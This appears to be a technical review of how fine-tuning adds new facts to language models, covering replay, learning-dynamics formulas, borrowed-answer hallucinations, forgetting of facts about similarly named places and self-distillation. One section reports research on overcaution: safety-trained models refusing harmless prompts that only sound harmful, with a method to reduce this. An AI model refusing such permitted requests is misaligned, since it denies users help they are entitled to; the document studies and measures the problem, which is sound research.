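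Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, offer a theoretical explanation for why replay works. In their analysis of a one-layer transformer, training on new data alone moves the weights towards a solution that fits only that data. Replay changes that solution, while penalties on weight changes affect only how quickly training approaches it. Their experiments with larger models on invented biographies agreed with this prediction, and even a small share of old data greatly reduced forgetting. They also propose a method in which the pre-trained model writes its own replay text, prompted by selected passages from the new data.

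### From invented people to deployed models

In a talk about the work, Zucchet and colleagues conclude that naive fine-tuning is unsuited to adding new knowledge to large language models. Their experiments support this for training on only new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning data usually contains familiar material too, which may act as replay. Kaplan and colleagues trained on an even mixture of known and unknown facts, which caused a substantial loss, but much less than a collapse.

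The sudden change of subject matter may also exaggerate how fast models forget. In a 2024 study, Chang and colleagues added new facts to the pre-training of a large language model. Each encounter with a fact slightly raised the probability the model gave it, and the gain faded gradually when the fact did not reappear. Zucchet and colleagues think their own models forgot faster because the training data changed more abruptly.

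Real names also carry information that invented ones lack. A surname can suggest a country of birth, so a model may make a reasonable guess about someone it has never read about. There is therefore no simple baseline for how confident a model should be when it knows nothing about a person. The biographies also contained no examples of declining to answer. The experiments show that unjustified confidence can develop along with recall, but they don't show whether a deployed model would still answer because of that confidence after learning to say "I don't know".

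Staged learning has some support outside synthetic data. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that the abilities to recall a fact and to recognise it emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. The biography experiments measured only recall, so they do not show whether a model that confidently gives a birthplace for an unfamiliar person could recognise the answer as false if asked to check it.

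## How learning one answer changes the answers to other questions

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, the answers about the old people changed, although none of the new biographies mentioned them. Learning dynamics is the study of such side effects. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) break the effect of a single training step into three factors, and use them to explain why a fine-tuned model might answer one question with material from the answer to another. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives a longer account.

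### One training step in three factors

Suppose a model takes one training step on question $u$, which has the target answer $y_u$. This also changes the probabilities of the possible answers to another question, $o$. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the new weights are

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(u)$$

where $\nabla_\theta L(u)$, the gradient of the loss, records how the loss on $u$ responds to a small change in each weight. For a small step, the change in the log-probabilities for $o$ is roughly their own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

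$$\Delta \log p(o) \approx \nabla_\theta \log p(o)\,(\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\;\nabla_\theta \log p(o)\,\big(\nabla_\theta L(u)\big)^\top$$

The weights affect both the probabilities and the loss only through the logits $z$. The chain rule therefore splits each gradient in two, into the effect of the weights on the logits and the effect of the logits on the result. Grouping the four pieces gives

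$$\Delta \log p(o) = -\eta\;\underbrace{\nabla_z \log p(o)}_{A(o)}\;\underbrace{\nabla_\theta z(o)\,\big(\nabla_\theta z(u)\big)^\top}_{K(o,u)}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_z L(u)\big)^\top}_{G(u)} + O(\eta^2)$$

The last term stands for errors that shrink with the square of the learning rate.

$G$ is the gap between the model's prediction for the training question and the target. For the usual fine-tuning loss, it equals $p(u) - e_{y_u}$, where $e_{y_u}$ is a list with a one for the target answer and zeros for the others. If the model gives the target a probability of 40%, the target's entry in $G$ is −0.6, while the entries for the other answers are positive or zero. Because of the minus sign at the front of the formula, the step pushes the target up and the other answers down. If the model already gives the target almost 100%, $G$ is close to zero and the step hardly changes any answer.

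$K$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similar the two questions are to the model. It is large when the logits for both questions depend on the same weights in the same way. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, $K$ is a $V \times V$ table, and Ren mostly works with its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a small test with handwritten digits, one training step on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to classify a 9 as a 4 but had almost no effect on how it classified a 0.

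The matrix $A = I - \mathbf{1}\,p(o)^\top$ depends only on the model's current prediction for $o$. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. This normalization is necessary because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, so raising all of them by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

### Two birthdays and one training step

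The formula is easiest to follow in a model with a linear read-out. Such a model turns each question into a list of numbers $h$, its features, and computes the logits as $z = Wh$. If training changes only $W$, then $K$ reduces to a single number, $h_o \cdot h_u$, which measures the overlap between the features of the two questions and is the same for every answer.

Let question A ask for Mia Holdner's month of birth, and let the only possible answers be April, June and October. The correct answer is April, and the model gives the three months probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Question B asks the same about another invented person, who was born in June. Here the model's probabilities are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. It now takes one step on question B, with June as the target and a learning rate of 1. The gap is

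$$G = (0.30,\ 0.40,\ 0.30) - (0,\ 1,\ 0) = (0.30,\ -0.60,\ 0.30)$$

If the overlap is 0.8, the logits for question A change by $-0.8\,G$, which is −0.24, +0.48 and −0.24. Multiplying each of A's probabilities by $e$ to the power of its logit's change gives 0.472, 0.485 and 0.079. Dividing these by their sum gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the result for an overlap of 0.1.

| Question A | April (correct) | June | October |
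|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After the step, overlap 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| After the step, overlap 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

With the larger overlap, June becomes slightly more likely than April. A model that always picks its most likely answer now gives a false month for Holdner, although the training step contained no information about her. With the smaller overlap, April remains much more likely than June.

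These figures come from applying the softmax to the new logits, and the three-factor formula only approximates them. The average logit change for question A, weighted by its probabilities, is −0.024, so the formula gives changes of −0.216 in April's log-probability and +0.504 in June's. The actual changes are −0.275 and +0.445. The difference is this large because a learning rate of 1 makes the step very large, and fine-tuning uses much smaller steps.

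Overlap can also help. If the other person had been born in April, the same step would have raised the probability of the correct answer for Holdner from 0.60 to 0.78. A model that kept every question separate would never make this kind of error, but it also couldn't apply what it learned from one question to any other.

The example also suggests why new facts do more damage than familiar ones. If B's features have length one, B's logits change by exactly $-G$, and A's logits always move 80% as far in the same direction. Both keep moving until the model has fitted B, so training on a fact the model already knows moves neither much. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that Unknown examples did most of their harm as PaLM 2-M fitted them. Real fine-tuning involves thousands of facts, whose effects on a given question may add up or cancel out.

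### From single answers to whole responses

During SFT, the model predicts each token of a response from the prompt and the earlier part of the reference response, whatever it would have written itself. Ren and Sutherland use this to treat the prompt and the response as one combined input, $\chi$. The change at position $m$ of an observed response is then a sum over all $L$ positions of the trained one:

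$$[\Delta \log p(\chi_o)]_m = -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} [A(\chi_o)]_m\,[K(\chi_o,\chi_u)]_{m,l}\,[G(\chi_u)]_l + O(\eta^2)$$

$K$ now compares two prompt-response pairs, which can be similar in their prompts, their responses, or both. The formula can therefore describe how learning one response to a prompt affects the probability of a different response to the same prompt.

This analysis covers a single training step. To extend it to a whole training run, Ren assumes that the ranking of similarities stays fairly stable, so that an example that strongly influences another early in training still does so later. In the digit experiment, the size of $K$ changed considerably, but the ranking mostly held after the first 30 or so passes through the data. Ren expects the assumption to be reasonable for fine-tuning, where the model's internal features usually change slowly, and less reasonable when training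 reshapes those features.

### Tracking 14 kinds of response

To test the account, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two datasets that pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. They used only the preferred responses for SFT. The models were four versions of Pythia, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two of Qwen1.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion.

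A model can produce too many responses to track them all, so the researchers chose 500 of the training prompts and prepared 14 types of response to each. Some were valid replies, including the preferred response, the rejected response and rephrasings of both. Others were grammatical but irrelevant, such as the preferred response to a different prompt or a random sentence written by ChatGPT. The rest were ungrammatical strings of shuffled words. During training, the researchers measured the log-probability that the model gave to each of these fixed responses and averaged the results over the 500 prompts.

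In one example from the thesis, a user asks how to get rid of cigarette smell in a room. The preferred response is "You mentioned something about a cigarette smell, can you tell me what happened?" The response borrowed from another training prompt suggests looking at next month's release schedule for games.

| Response to the training prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Its own preferred response | Rises throughout |
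| Rephrasings of that response | Rises, then falls |
| Preferred response to a prompt from the test set | Rises, then falls |
| Preferred response to another training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| Shuffled words | Falls throughout |

Ren explains the rise and fall in the rephrasings' probability by two opposing effects. Learning the trained response raises the probability of similar responses, including the rephrasings, but it also takes probability from all other responses. The first effect is stronger early in training. As the model becomes confident in the trained response, $G$ shrinks, the first effect weakens, and the rephrasings start to become less likely. The shuffled strings are too unlike the trained response to gain much from the first effect, so their probability falls from the beginning.

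Another comparison supports the role of similarity. Preferred responses from the test set, which resemble the training data in style and purpose, began to fall later than ChatGPT's random sentences. The explanation for the turning point is less precise. Both pressures in the formula depend on $G$, so if $G$ only shrank, both would weaken together and a rising response would rise more slowly. For it to start falling, something else must also change, such as the mix of tokens that $G$ pushes down or the model's current prediction for the rephrasing.

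### Answers borrowed from other questions

Throughout training, the model became more likely to answer a prompt with a response that belonged to a different prompt in the dataset. For example, a response about game releases became more probable in a conversation about cigarette smell, though it made no sense there and the training data never paired the two. Ren and Sutherland give two reasons for this. The response resembles the prompt's own preferred response, since both are helpful replies from the same dataset. The model is also learning the response as the answer to its original prompt, and part of that learning carries over to other prompts, especially those on related topics.

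The responses from the test set serve as a control. They are also preferred responses to other prompts in the same dataset, but the model never trains on them, so only the first of these forces affects them. Their probability rose and then fell, while that of the borrowed responses kept rising. Training on the response text is therefore a good explanation for the difference. This is worrying for factual accuracy because a correct answer to one question can be a false answer to another.

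It is much less clear that the models became more likely to produce the borrowed responses. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the model predicts each token after reading the response's earlier tokens. It could therefore learn to continue a familiar response without becoming more likely to start it. For example, a response of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 10%, has a total probability of $10^{-20}$. If training doubles the probability of every token except the first, the total rises by a factor of about 520,000, but only to about $5 \times 10^{-15}$, and the model begins the response just as rarely as before. Plotting the first few tokens separately would help distinguish this kind of memorisation from a real tendency to give the wrong answer.

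Ren gives a programming example of what a borrowed answer might look like. A user asks for a Python function that uses the scikit-learn library to calculate the F1 score, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy. The model's code imports a function called "fscore" from the library's metrics module. No such function exists there, but people discussing the F1 score in forums may have used the word informally. A model that has learned from such text could reuse the word in code, where function names must be exact.

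Ren takes this error category from *HALoGEN* (2025), a study by Ravichander and colleagues that traces models' false statements back to pre-training text. They call an error type B if the false statement appears in that text, or if the text contains a statement that loses its meaning out of context. In type A errors, the text contained the correct fact. In type C errors, it contained neither the correct fact nor the false statement.

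Ravichander and colleagues searched text for the names of software packages that eight models had invented. Only OLMo's developers had published their training data, so for the other models the researchers searched public collections of web text, which may differ from what those models were trained on. The share of invented names that appeared in the text ranged from 38% for OLMo to 72% for Llama-3-70B, but the samples were small (21 of 29 names for Llama-3-70B). Some of the names they found referred to files within a particular project, while others were obsolete packages or functions inside a different package.

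These results show that many invented names have a plausible source, but they don't connect the errors to fine-tuning. Ravichander and colleagues did not compare models before and after fine-tuning. The source they found was also pre-training text, while the borrowed responses in Ren and Sutherland's experiment came from the fine-tuning set. Other errors don't fit the pattern well. When models described meetings between historical figures who had never met, the two names rarely appeared together in any document. When Llama models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the text usually contained the right one.

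### How far the explanation goes

Ren and Sutherland call their account a "hypothetical explanation" of why fine-tuning strengthens specific types of hallucination. Their abstract also mentions the repetition of simple phrases, which they link to the way preference training lowers the probability of rejected responses. For SFT, they measured the probabilities of responses they had chosen in advance. They did not count the false statements the models made before and after training, and much of the data was ordinary conversation with no single correct answer. Their results therefore don't show whether borrowing from other answers causes false answers, or how many.

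Ren acknowledges that a model's confidence can change without a change in what it can do. The analysis also reduces $K$ to its overall size, even though the full table affects which tokens become more likely and which become less likely. When two questions have a large $K$, learning the answer to one could therefore improve the answer to the other, as in the example of two people born in April. The framework treats the transformer as a general network, without modelling attention or the layers that store facts.

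Since similar prompts seem to encourage borrowing, Ren suggests more explicit prompts as a possible remedy, for instance by making clear whether a text is working code or casual discussion. This might reduce the overlap between the two, but Ren did not test whether it reduces false answers. Based on the formula, a more direct intervention would be to make $K$ smaller for pairs of questions that should have different answers.

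### Refusals that spread to harmless prompts

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a different problem in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. In the formula, learning to refuse one prompt makes the model more likely to refuse another through $K$.

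The researchers first reproduced the problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned each on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In the smallest model, the probability of a refusal temporarily reached about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

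Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ from only the first token of the response, which largely determines whether a model refuses. They compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 that only sounded harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the harmful prompts and those that only sounded harmful was high and stayed fairly stable throughout fine-tuning. This supports Ren's assumption that similarities are stable, though the set of prompts was small and the measurement was approximate.

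To fix this, Lu and colleagues add a stage before the safety training. It uses 250 prompts that only sound harmful and 500 that are harmful, and trains the model to give the two groups different internal features at a middle layer while the later layers stay frozen. The stage uses contrastive learning, which pulls examples from the same group together and pushes different groups apart. They prove, under several simplifying assumptions, that this lowers an upper bound on $K$, and they also measured a much lower similarity between the two groups after this stage. They then ran the same safety training as before. The table gives results with and without the extra stage. OR-Bench is a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and were not used in training, while MMLU and OpenBookQA test general knowledge and science.

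| Model | Extra stage | Harmless prompts answered (OR-Bench) | Safe responses to harmful prompts | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 72% | 72% | 59% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 83% | 81% | 58% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 34% | 95% | 71% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 71% | 94% | 70% | 44% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 59% | 93% | 61% | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 85% | 91% | 59% | 39% |

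All three models answered more of the harmless prompts, and safety changed little or improved. Adding harmless prompts to the ordinary fine-tuning data instead raised the OR-Bench result to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B, left it at 59% for Llama-3-8B and lowered it slightly for the smallest model, so extra harmless prompts alone don't explain the gain. The experiment is stronger evidence that similarity matters than the probability curves alone, because Lu and colleagues changed the similarity and measured the models' responses. But the extra stage also changes other things inside the model, so $K$ may not explain all of the improvement.

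The models lost some general ability. Scores fell by one or two points on MMLU and by three to six on OpenBookQA. Qwen2.5-7B improved on two other science tests, but Llama-3-8B got worse on every knowledge test in the study. When another language model compared responses, the two larger models won about 46% of the time against models without the extra stage, below the 50% expected if they were equally good. Lu and colleagues expected some loss of stored knowledge because nothing in the contrastive stage protects it.

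An unnecessary refusal is not a hallucination, and refusals are an easier case than facts because a developer has only two groups of prompts to separate and can collect examples of both in advance. For birthdays, the method would have to separate thousands of dates from one another while keeping the shared features that let the model recognise a question about a birthday. Lu and colleagues did not test their method on factual questions, and its effect on the knowledge scores suggests that a version for facts would also need to protect what the model already knows.

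## Why facts about similar names overwrite each other

In Ren and Sutherland's formula, how much training on one question affects a model's answer to another depends on how similar the two questions are to the model. Kaplan and colleagues tested this idea by teaching a model up to a million invented facts about places and varying only the kind of name the places had. The model lost many of the facts it had known about real places when the names resembled real ones, but very few when the names were random identifiers.

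### The loss and three possible causes

Kaplan and colleagues found that a small Qwen model lost about 15 points on held-out facts when it learned 8,000 unknown facts, and they wanted to explain why. Accuracy levelled off at 78% once the model had learned nearly all of the unknown facts, while a model trained without them ended at 96%. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ended at about 85% with unknown facts and at 95% to 97% without them.

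They considered three explanations, which lead to different predictions:

- Limited capacity: new facts push out old ones because the model has little room left. The loss should grow with the number of new facts, whatever their names look like.
- A learned answering habit: fine-tuning teaches the model to produce an answer whether or not it knows one. The loss should appear whenever the training data contain unknown facts.
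- Interference: learning a new fact changes internal features that old facts also use. The loss should be greatest when the new names resemble the old ones.

The capacity hypothesis draws on *Physics of Language Models* (2024), in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies and compared how much each model could recall with its size. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) includes a later estimate and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

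Allen-Zhu and Li also give a formula for the room a set of facts needs. For $N$ names out of $N_0$ possible ones, each with one of $D$ possible values, the number of bits is roughly

$$N\log_2\frac{N_0}{N} + N\log_2 D$$

plus a small amount for the list of values itself. A million identifiers of eight hexadecimal digits, each paired with one of about 200 countries, need about 12 million bits for the identifiers and 8 million for the countries. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold 3 billion bits, so these facts would fill less than 1% of it. Even if pre-training had already filled the model, an evenly spread loss would be about 1% of its contents.

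Models trained on web text may have less capacity for useful facts than this suggests. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven eighths of the training text was worthless, and the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each useful fact appeared 100 times in training. So arithmetic alone can't rule out a shortage of capacity.

### Invented places with two kinds of names

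All the invented facts answer the question "Which country is X located in?", so the wording and the type of answer stay the same. To make name-like strings, Kaplan and colleagues split real place names into tokens and sorted the tokens by position. They joined the first token of one name to the last token of another, sometimes with a middle token in between, so Bergamo and Pasadena gave "Bergadena". They discarded any result that matched a real place. The identifiers were strings such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each invented place a real country at random, and the countries appeared about equally often.

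The researchers fine-tuned the model on sets of between 1,000 and a million such facts. In every case it learned all the invented facts and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly, but how much it forgot depended on the kind of name. With identifiers, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by 0 to 4 points from its peak, regardless of set size. With name-like strings, it fell by several points in the smaller sets and by 39 points at a million facts.

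In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels. After a million facts, name-like places caused a loss of 38 to 41 points with each type of answer, while identifiers caused a loss of about 4.

A shortage of room can't easily explain these results, because a million identifiers also take up space. The answering habit is also an unlikely cause of this forgetting, since both sets trained the model to answer a million unfamiliar questions. However, the identifiers all start with "Loc_", so the model could learn to treat them as a separate class of question without changing how it handles ordinary names.

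### Four degrees of similarity

To get intermediate cases, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens in each name-like string with tokens from identifiers. They then measured the cosine similarity between the original model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also trained a simple classifier on these representations to tell real cities from things that aren't places, and it gave real cities an average probability of 0.91. The table shows both measures and the forgetting after fine-tuning on 10,000 invented places of each kind.

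| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Classifier's probability of "city" | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rises with similarity. The similarities come from the model before fine-tuning, so forgetting can't have caused them. Their order was the same at all but the earliest layers and in two smaller repeats. The classifier's results are less robust, because they followed this order only in the last few layers and one of the two repeats did not reproduce that pattern.

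It is less clear what kind of similarity matters. Kaplan and colleagues describe the overlap as semantic, but they varied the spelling. "Bergadena" shares tokens with Bergamo and Pasadena, so learning its country changes how the model processes pieces of those real names. Replacing tokens makes a name less like a city's, but it also means the name shares fewer tokens with real city names. To separate these two effects, researchers would need city-like names that share no tokens with the held-out places.

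Some of the loss may come from the model learning to ignore the spelling of place names, rather than from overwriting stored facts. Spelling is a clue to a place's location, and a model may rely partly on it for smaller towns. Training on a million city-like names with random countries would teach the model to ignore this clue, while training on identifiers would not. The control experiment doesn't rule this out, because it also assigned the answers at random. A better test would give each invented name a country that suits its spelling.

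### Changes inside the model

If new facts interfere with old ones, the model's representations of the old places might change. Kaplan and colleagues tracked these representations at layer 14 of 28, defining drift as one minus the cosine similarity between a place's current and original representations. With 10,000 invented places, drift reached about 5% during the first pass through the data for both identifiers and name-like strings. It then stayed there for identifiers but rose to about 11% for name-like strings. When the researchers used self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities, drift stayed near 5% even with name-like strings.

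The held-out places did not all shift together. With name-like strings, the cosine similarity between pairs of held-out places changed by about 0.07 on average. Their average similarity to the invented places fell by about 0.09. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model forms separate clusters for the new places and pushes nearby old ones aside.

The drift measurements fit the interference hypothesis, but they cover only one layer and don't show that drift causes wrong answers. Researchers could test for causation by restoring a place's original representation in the fine-tuned model and checking whether the model names the correct country again.

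In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights directly to replace a chosen fact. They trained a small transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, and the model's representations took on the same ring structure. Editing one fact also distorted the representations of other entities and sometimes destroyed the ring structure completely. The distortion was worse when the edit moved an entity further around its ring. Llama and Mamba models showed similar distortion in their representations of the days of the week. Unlike the location of an invented town, however, these edits contradicted facts the models had already learned.

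*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes two ways such changes can cause forgetting. A feature may lose some of its share of the network's capacity, or it may survive while later layers stop reading it correctly. The paper demonstrates its method on an image model, so it supports the general idea of interference more than any specific claim about stored facts.

### Stored facts as an associative memory

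Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of overlap with an associative memory, a mathematical model that stores pairs of vectors. Each place $x$ has a key $k_x$, which is the model's internal representation of it, and each country $y$ has an answer vector $u_y$. If $a(x)$ is the correct country for place $x$, the memory is a table of numbers $W$ that adds up all the pairs:

$$W = \sum_x u_{a(x)}\,k_x^\top$$

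To answer a question about place $x$, the model gives each country $y$ the score $s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$ and picks the highest. If all keys were at right angles to one another, the lookup for Milan would return only Milan's country. But at most $d$ keys can be at right angles to one another in $d$ dimensions. With more than $d$ places, some keys must overlap, and the lookup for a place whose key overlaps others also returns traces of those places' answers.

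A memory with $d^2$ weights can still hold far more than $d$ facts when the keys are random. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that the number of facts it can store then grows almost in proportion to the number of weights.

Now suppose the model takes one training step on a new fact $j$, with key $k_j$ and answer $a_j$. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of all answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities, the table changes by

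$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_j^\top$$

For a held-out place $h$, the score of country $y$ then changes by

$$u_y^\top \Delta W_j\, k_h = \eta\;\underbrace{u_y^\top (u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)}_{\text{answer side}}\;\underbrace{k_j^\top k_h}_{\text{key overlap } \rho_{jh}}$$

The answer side determines which countries gain and which lose, and the key overlap determines how much of that change reaches the held-out place. The one-step calculation for a linear read-out in Ren and Sutherland's framework has the same form.

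For example, suppose the model gives Italy a probability of 60% and Greece 10% as the location of Bergadena, then learns that Bergadena is in Greece. If the learning rate is 1 and the answer vectors are at right angles with length 1, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.9 times the overlap and Italy's falls by 0.6 times the overlap. Italy's lead over Greece therefore shrinks by 1.05 if the overlap is 0.7, but only by 0.15 if it is 0.1.

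A large training set pushes the scores in many directions, and these pushes partly cancel out. Their typical combined size grows with the square root of the accumulated squared overlap,

$$S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_{jh}^2$$

where $M$ is the number of new facts. The model forgets the held-out fact when the combined push exceeds its margin $m_h$, the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival. Kaplan and colleagues arrive at the rule

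$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely with a larger $S_h$ or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger margin or more dimensions. The dimension matters because random answer vectors overlap less when there are more dimensions, so a push towards one country has less effect on the others. This short form leaves out the direct pull of each new answer, as in the Bergadena example. The full version subtracts that pull from the margin.

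The role of the margin is also consistent with their finding that fine-tuning reduced accuracy more on MaybeKnown facts than on reliably known ones. The original model answered MaybeKnown facts correctly under only some prompts, so their margins are probably small. In the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown questions fell 21 points, from about 64% before fine-tuning to 43%, compared with a drop of about 13 points for reliably known facts. The two larger models lost 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts and 11 to 12 on reliably known ones.

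The drift measurements fit the associative memory model less well. The model's derivation assumes that keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, so all the damage comes from changes in $W$. But the representations of the held-out places moved, and they moved most in the runs with the most forgetting. If that movement causes some of the wrong answers, the model leaves out part of the mechanism.

### Testing the forgetting rule

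The published similarities allow a rough test. If every key has length one and every invented place has the average similarity to a held-out one, $S$ is the number of new facts multiplied by the square of that similarity.

| New facts | $S$ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 identifiers | about 2,000 | 2.1 points |
| 10,000 name-like strings | about 5,000 | 10.3 points |
| 1,000,000 identifiers | about 200,000 | about 4 points |
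| 1,000,000 name-like strings | about 500,000 | 39 points |

The rule correctly orders sets of the same size, including the two intermediate conditions at 10,000 facts, where $S$ is about 3,400 and 4,100. But it fails for a million identifiers compared with 10,000 name-like strings. The identifiers have an $S$ about 40 times as large, which should make the typical push about six times as strong, yet they caused less than half as much forgetting.

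Using averages doesn't explain this failure. A squared cosine can't exceed 1, so $S$ is at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like strings, and variation around the average could only raise the figure for the identifiers. Differences in key length would explain it only if the name-like strings had keys several times as long as those of the identifiers.

A more likely reason is that raw cosine similarity overstates how much the identifiers have in common with cities. A model's representations can share a large component that has little to do with the particular name. When Kaplan and colleagues averaged the representations over all the tokens in a name, every kind of name, even the identifiers, came close to the maximum similarity in the middle layers. A shared component affects all places in much the same way, and the countries in the training data are evenly balanced, so its effects should largely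 cancel out or be corrected by further training.

Centring, which subtracts the average representation before measuring similarity, would remove this shared component. The appendix on similarity reports plain average cosines and doesn't mention centring, and the mathematical derivation uses ordinary products of keys. The rule gives the right order only if the identifiers' overlap is less than a tenth of the name-like strings' overlap. If the shared component contributes 0.44 to every similarity, removing it and rescaling the rest to length one leaves overlaps of about 0.02 for the identifiers and 0.48 for the name-like strings. $S$ is then about 320 for a million identifiers and 2,300 for 10,000 name-like strings, which is the right order. If the component contributes only 0.40, the values of $S$ are about 6,900 and 2,700, and the order is wrong again. Centring could therefore correct the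 order, but only if the shared component accounts for nearly all of the identifiers' similarity to real cities.

A nonlinear memory would also reduce the influence of weak overlaps. In a two-layer network that Nichani and colleagues analyse, the overlap is raised to a power, which shrinks small values much more than large ones. Raising the raw similarities to the sixth power would be enough to give the right order, but their construction would need about $d^6$ hidden units, far more than any real layer has.

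The same work gives another reason to doubt that a single linear memory describes the real model. The proof for the linear case assumes that no two places share an answer. Without that assumption, the memory may hold as few as $d$ facts. In the largest sets, roughly 5,000 places share each country, yet the model learned all the facts.

By stating that they use the rule only to predict orderings, Kaplan and colleagues concede that it can't predict how many facts a model will lose or explain why a rise in similarity from 0.58 to 0.64 nearly doubled the loss. However, with the published similarities, the rule predicts the wrong order for a million identifiers and 10,000 name-like strings.

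They prove only an upper limit on how much the random pushes vary. This is weaker than the rule, because a larger $S$ allows more forgetting without making it certain. The proof also assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none of these is the correct answer to the held-out question. The researchers acknowledge that their data violate both assumptions. When answers repeat, the limit also depends on how often they do. Each country is the answer about 50 times in a set of 10,000 facts and 5,000 times in a set of a million. The proof therefore gives more support to comparisons between sets of the same size, where the predicted order is correct.

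A stricter test would calculate a centred $S$ for each held-out place and check whether the places with the highest values are the first the model forgets. If they are, a developer could estimate before training which known facts are most at risk from a new dataset and mix those facts into the training data. Developers can rarely avoid similar names, because they don't choose the names of real towns and people.

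### Questions the model could never answer

All these measurements concern facts the model knew before fine-tuning. Every training response named a country or gave a label in its place, so training on identifiers may have encouraged guessing as much as training on name-like strings did. A model with this habit could make up locations for towns it knew nothing about and still place Milan in Italy, so its accuracy on the held-out facts wouldn't change. The experiment therefore suggests that a habit of guessing doesn't explain the loss of known facts, but it doesn't test whether the habit causes hallucinations about unknown ones.

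## Self-distillation and partial freezing as remedies

If learning new facts distorts a model's answers about similar names, a developer can try to limit the distortion or keep the model from learning the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested both approaches with a small Qwen model and a mixture of known and unknown facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture had lowered the model's score on held-out facts by about 15 points. Self-distillation, which penalises departures from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers protected the old facts slightly better, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

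### Training against a frozen copy

The self-distillation procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the original model each question 20 times, with three randomly chosen solved examples in each prompt, and sort the facts into known and unknown.
2. Fine-tune the model for one pass on known facts alone, so that it learns the question-and-answer format.
3. Save a copy of the model and freeze its weights. This copy is the teacher.
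4. Continue fine-tuning on the known and unknown facts together, with a loss that also penalises differences from the teacher.

The loss in the last step is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}_{t} \,\|\, p^{\theta}_{t}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, $M$ is the number of token positions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both distributions use the temperature $\tau$. Kaplan and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 16 examples.

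After 50 passes, the model trained with self-distillation answered 90.8% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 78.0% after standard fine-tuning. It had learned slightly fewer of the new facts, 93.4% compared with 94.6%. Self-distillation also slowed learning somewhat and required extra memory and computation to run the teacher on every batch.

The 2-point drop is from a peak of 93% early in training. A model trained only on known facts ended at 95.8%, 5 points higher than the model trained with self-distillation. Relative to that model, self-distillation removed about 70% of the damage, and about 80% in the two larger models. The benefit was greater for MaybeKnown facts, on which the small model ended at about 58% with self-distillation and 43% without it.

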